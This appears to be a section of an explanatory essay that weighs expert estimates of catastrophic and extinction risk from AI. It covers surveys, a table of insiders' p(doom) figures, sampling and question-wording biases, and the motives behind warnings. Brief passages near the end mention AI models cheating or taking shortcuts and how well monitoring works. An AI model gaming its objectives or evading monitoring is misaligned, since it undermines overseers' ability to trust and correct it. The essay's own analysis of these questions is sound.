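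The study also defined "catastrophic" broadly, counting any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would have qualified. The United States recovered from Katrina, so the study's percentages are not estimates of the irreversible catastrophe in premise 4. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

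The experts rated users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. But they held developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and other rule-makers, most responsible for reducing the risks. If the experts are right, the companies best placed to prevent the harm would suffer less of it than their customers, which supports premise 3.

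The study offers less support for premise 5. The experts clearly thought sensible measures would help, but the survey did not specify any, so each expert imagined their own. These could have included voluntary steps by companies as well as laws.

### What people inside the companies say

The highest figures usually come from individuals. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has published filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In his interview, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin flip, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more, which he calls absurdly high.

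The table adds figures from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026), *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), and a debate published by Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, and people who use it often don't say which disaster they mean.

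| Person | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Alexander Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | 25% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
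| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |

Amodei gave his figure at an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025. In a podcast interview two years earlier, he had put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). That estimate included wars and deliberate misuse, and many such disasters would leave survivors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, that the companies are warning of a good chance that "human life ends". Russell's description fits Irving's and Hubinger's statements but goes further than Amodei's.

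Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, told people not to trust any of these estimates of the probability of doom from AI, though he offered his own guess that it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton likewise told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and had published 12 of its 22 interviews when SMARTmania reported on them. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that some well-placed people are very worried, but not what share of their colleagues are.

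Larger surveys have a milder form of this problem. Saeri and colleagues could trace 163 of their experts to 826 invitations, while the others came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had averaged 16.2 per cent on a similar question in 2023. The questions differed slightly and were asked more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

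AI Impacts chose whom to invite, which is better, but only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people it invited replied. Of those who answered, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up 34 per cent of the people invited. If they were three times as likely, they would make up 26 per cent. Even with a bias that strong, a large minority of the field would be seriously worried.

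*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may also have the opposite bias, over-representing researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The leader of AI Impacts' survey argues in the group's *FAQ* that people underrate its method because of misunderstandings. In the 2023 round, the group paid participants and told them little about the questions before they agreed to take part, which should have made worry about AI less of a factor in who replied.

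Even with a perfect sample, the wording of a question can affect the estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others about the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Presumably the mention of losing control raised the estimates by giving people a vivid story to think about.

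Estimated dates also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2024 thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Newspapers can make a forecast even less clear. The Los Angeles Times quoted Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", but its summary at the top of the page said "this decade", which has only about four years left.

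Sources can also agree because one repeats another, which is easy to mistake for confirmation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The models learned from text that includes the earlier surveys and years of argument about them, so their answers are some evidence of what people have written but not independent evidence about the danger.

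### Can anyone estimate an unprecedented event?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to behave like a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In September 2026 they argued again that the people who offer them draw on no special knowledge. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a tested theory of how one would happen, so estimates of AI risk rest only on personal judgement.

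Forecasters cannot earn trust in their estimates of AI catastrophe as they can with elections, where they soon find out whether they were right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The first gives ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 90 per cent, and the second about 99 per cent. If ten years do pass without one, we learn almost nothing about which forecaster was right, even though one estimate is ten times the other.

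"No special knowledge" is slightly overstated. People who train models know more than outsiders about how often the models cheat and how well monitoring works, which bears directly on premise 1. But the probability of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, whether ordinary defences would hold and whether people could recover, and a career in machine learning gives no particular insight into those questions.

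The usual reply to doubts about these estimates is that people have to decide anyway, and that a government waiting for a reliable probability is treating the risk as small in the meantime. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little empirical evidence and that experts' guesses may be the best available. He adds that analysts can also handle uncertainty without asking for probabilities.

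We can work out how large the risk would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and would prevent one catastrophe in ten, and a catastrophe costs $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of a catastrophe is above 1 per cent. If we treat the survey figures as estimates of this event, the rule is worthwhile at the AI researchers' 10 per cent and Irving's 50 per cent, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents one catastrophe in a hundred would be worthwhile above 0.1 per cent, and so at all three estimates.

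Rough numbers are therefore useful for deciding on cheap measures, but less useful for expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that "one in ten" and "one in a hundred" are also guesses. Anyone proposing a rule therefore needs evidence that it works, and a survey about the likelihood of catastrophe cannot provide that evidence.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and many have predicted slower progress than occurred. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached it in July 2025. In 2016, respondents to AI Impacts' surveys thought machines that outdo people at every task were 45 years away, and by 2024 they thought such machines were 18 years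 away. Revising a forecast doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, but revisions this large suggest that the earlier forecasts underestimated the pace.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events or persuasion. An essay by a critic on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that both predictions have already failed or soon will.

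Foreseeing rapid progress in AI does not make someone a reliable forecaster of catastrophe. Hinton, who saw the promise of neural networks decades before most of his colleagues, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists. He was largely right about the technology but wrong about what people would do with it, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on both. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results, it found no clear link between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

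### Do they warn because it pays?

Some critics think company leaders talk about extinction to sell their products, because such warnings make the technology seem powerful. Others suspect they want rules that would hurt their rivals. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, said in 2023 that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to bring about laws that would burden open-source competitors. Ng invests in AI start-ups, so he also had an interest in the outcome.

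Both accusations are plausible, but neither explains the warnings that Turing and Wiener gave before there were AI companies or products to promote. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before the founding of OpenAI. Advertising also explains some warnings better than others. A company may attract investors by saying its model is dangerously capable, but saying the model ignores instructions would make it harder to sell as an agent to customers such as banks.

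People who leave AI companies have less to gain from promoting them. Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the fear is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down in public, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). That would be the opposite of what the critics allege, but it rests on his account of private conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, said he quit because its "culture is broken".

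Turner resigned from Google DeepMind because of its contract with the Pentagon, not because of the risk of extinction, and he thinks technical work on alignment is going better than expected. He still puts the chance of doom at 25 per cent.

People who leave AI companies can still have a personal interest in what they say about AI. Coxon's announcement drew 169 million views, and former insiders can find work at organisations that raise money by warning about AI. They may also lack the relevant expertise. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had in fact spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that experience was in training models rather than predicting what societies do with them.

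Sceptics have financial interests as well. LeCun's company is built on the idea that language models are the wrong approach, and Jensen Huang, who opposes heavy regulation, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Dismissing claims because of a financial interest would rule out nearly everyone who knows much about the subject.

An expert's motive matters most when we have only their word to go on. If an executive would warn of danger whether or not he believed in it, his warning isn't evidence of what he believes. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, telling viewers of her Palisade interview to distrust her because the laboratory pays her. A researcher who gives up a fortune to issue the same warning almost certainly believes it, but can still be wrong. Stockton Rush, for example, staked his life on his mistaken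 belief that the Titan submersible was safe.

Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. The rate at which Thaman's models took shortcuts did not depend on what anyone hoped to gain from the result, and Hugging Face could examine its own systems after the break-in. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that security specialists responded to Coxon's warning by pointing to incidents like these. They said such incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. Readers can accept that argument without trusting Coxon or settling on a probability of extinction.
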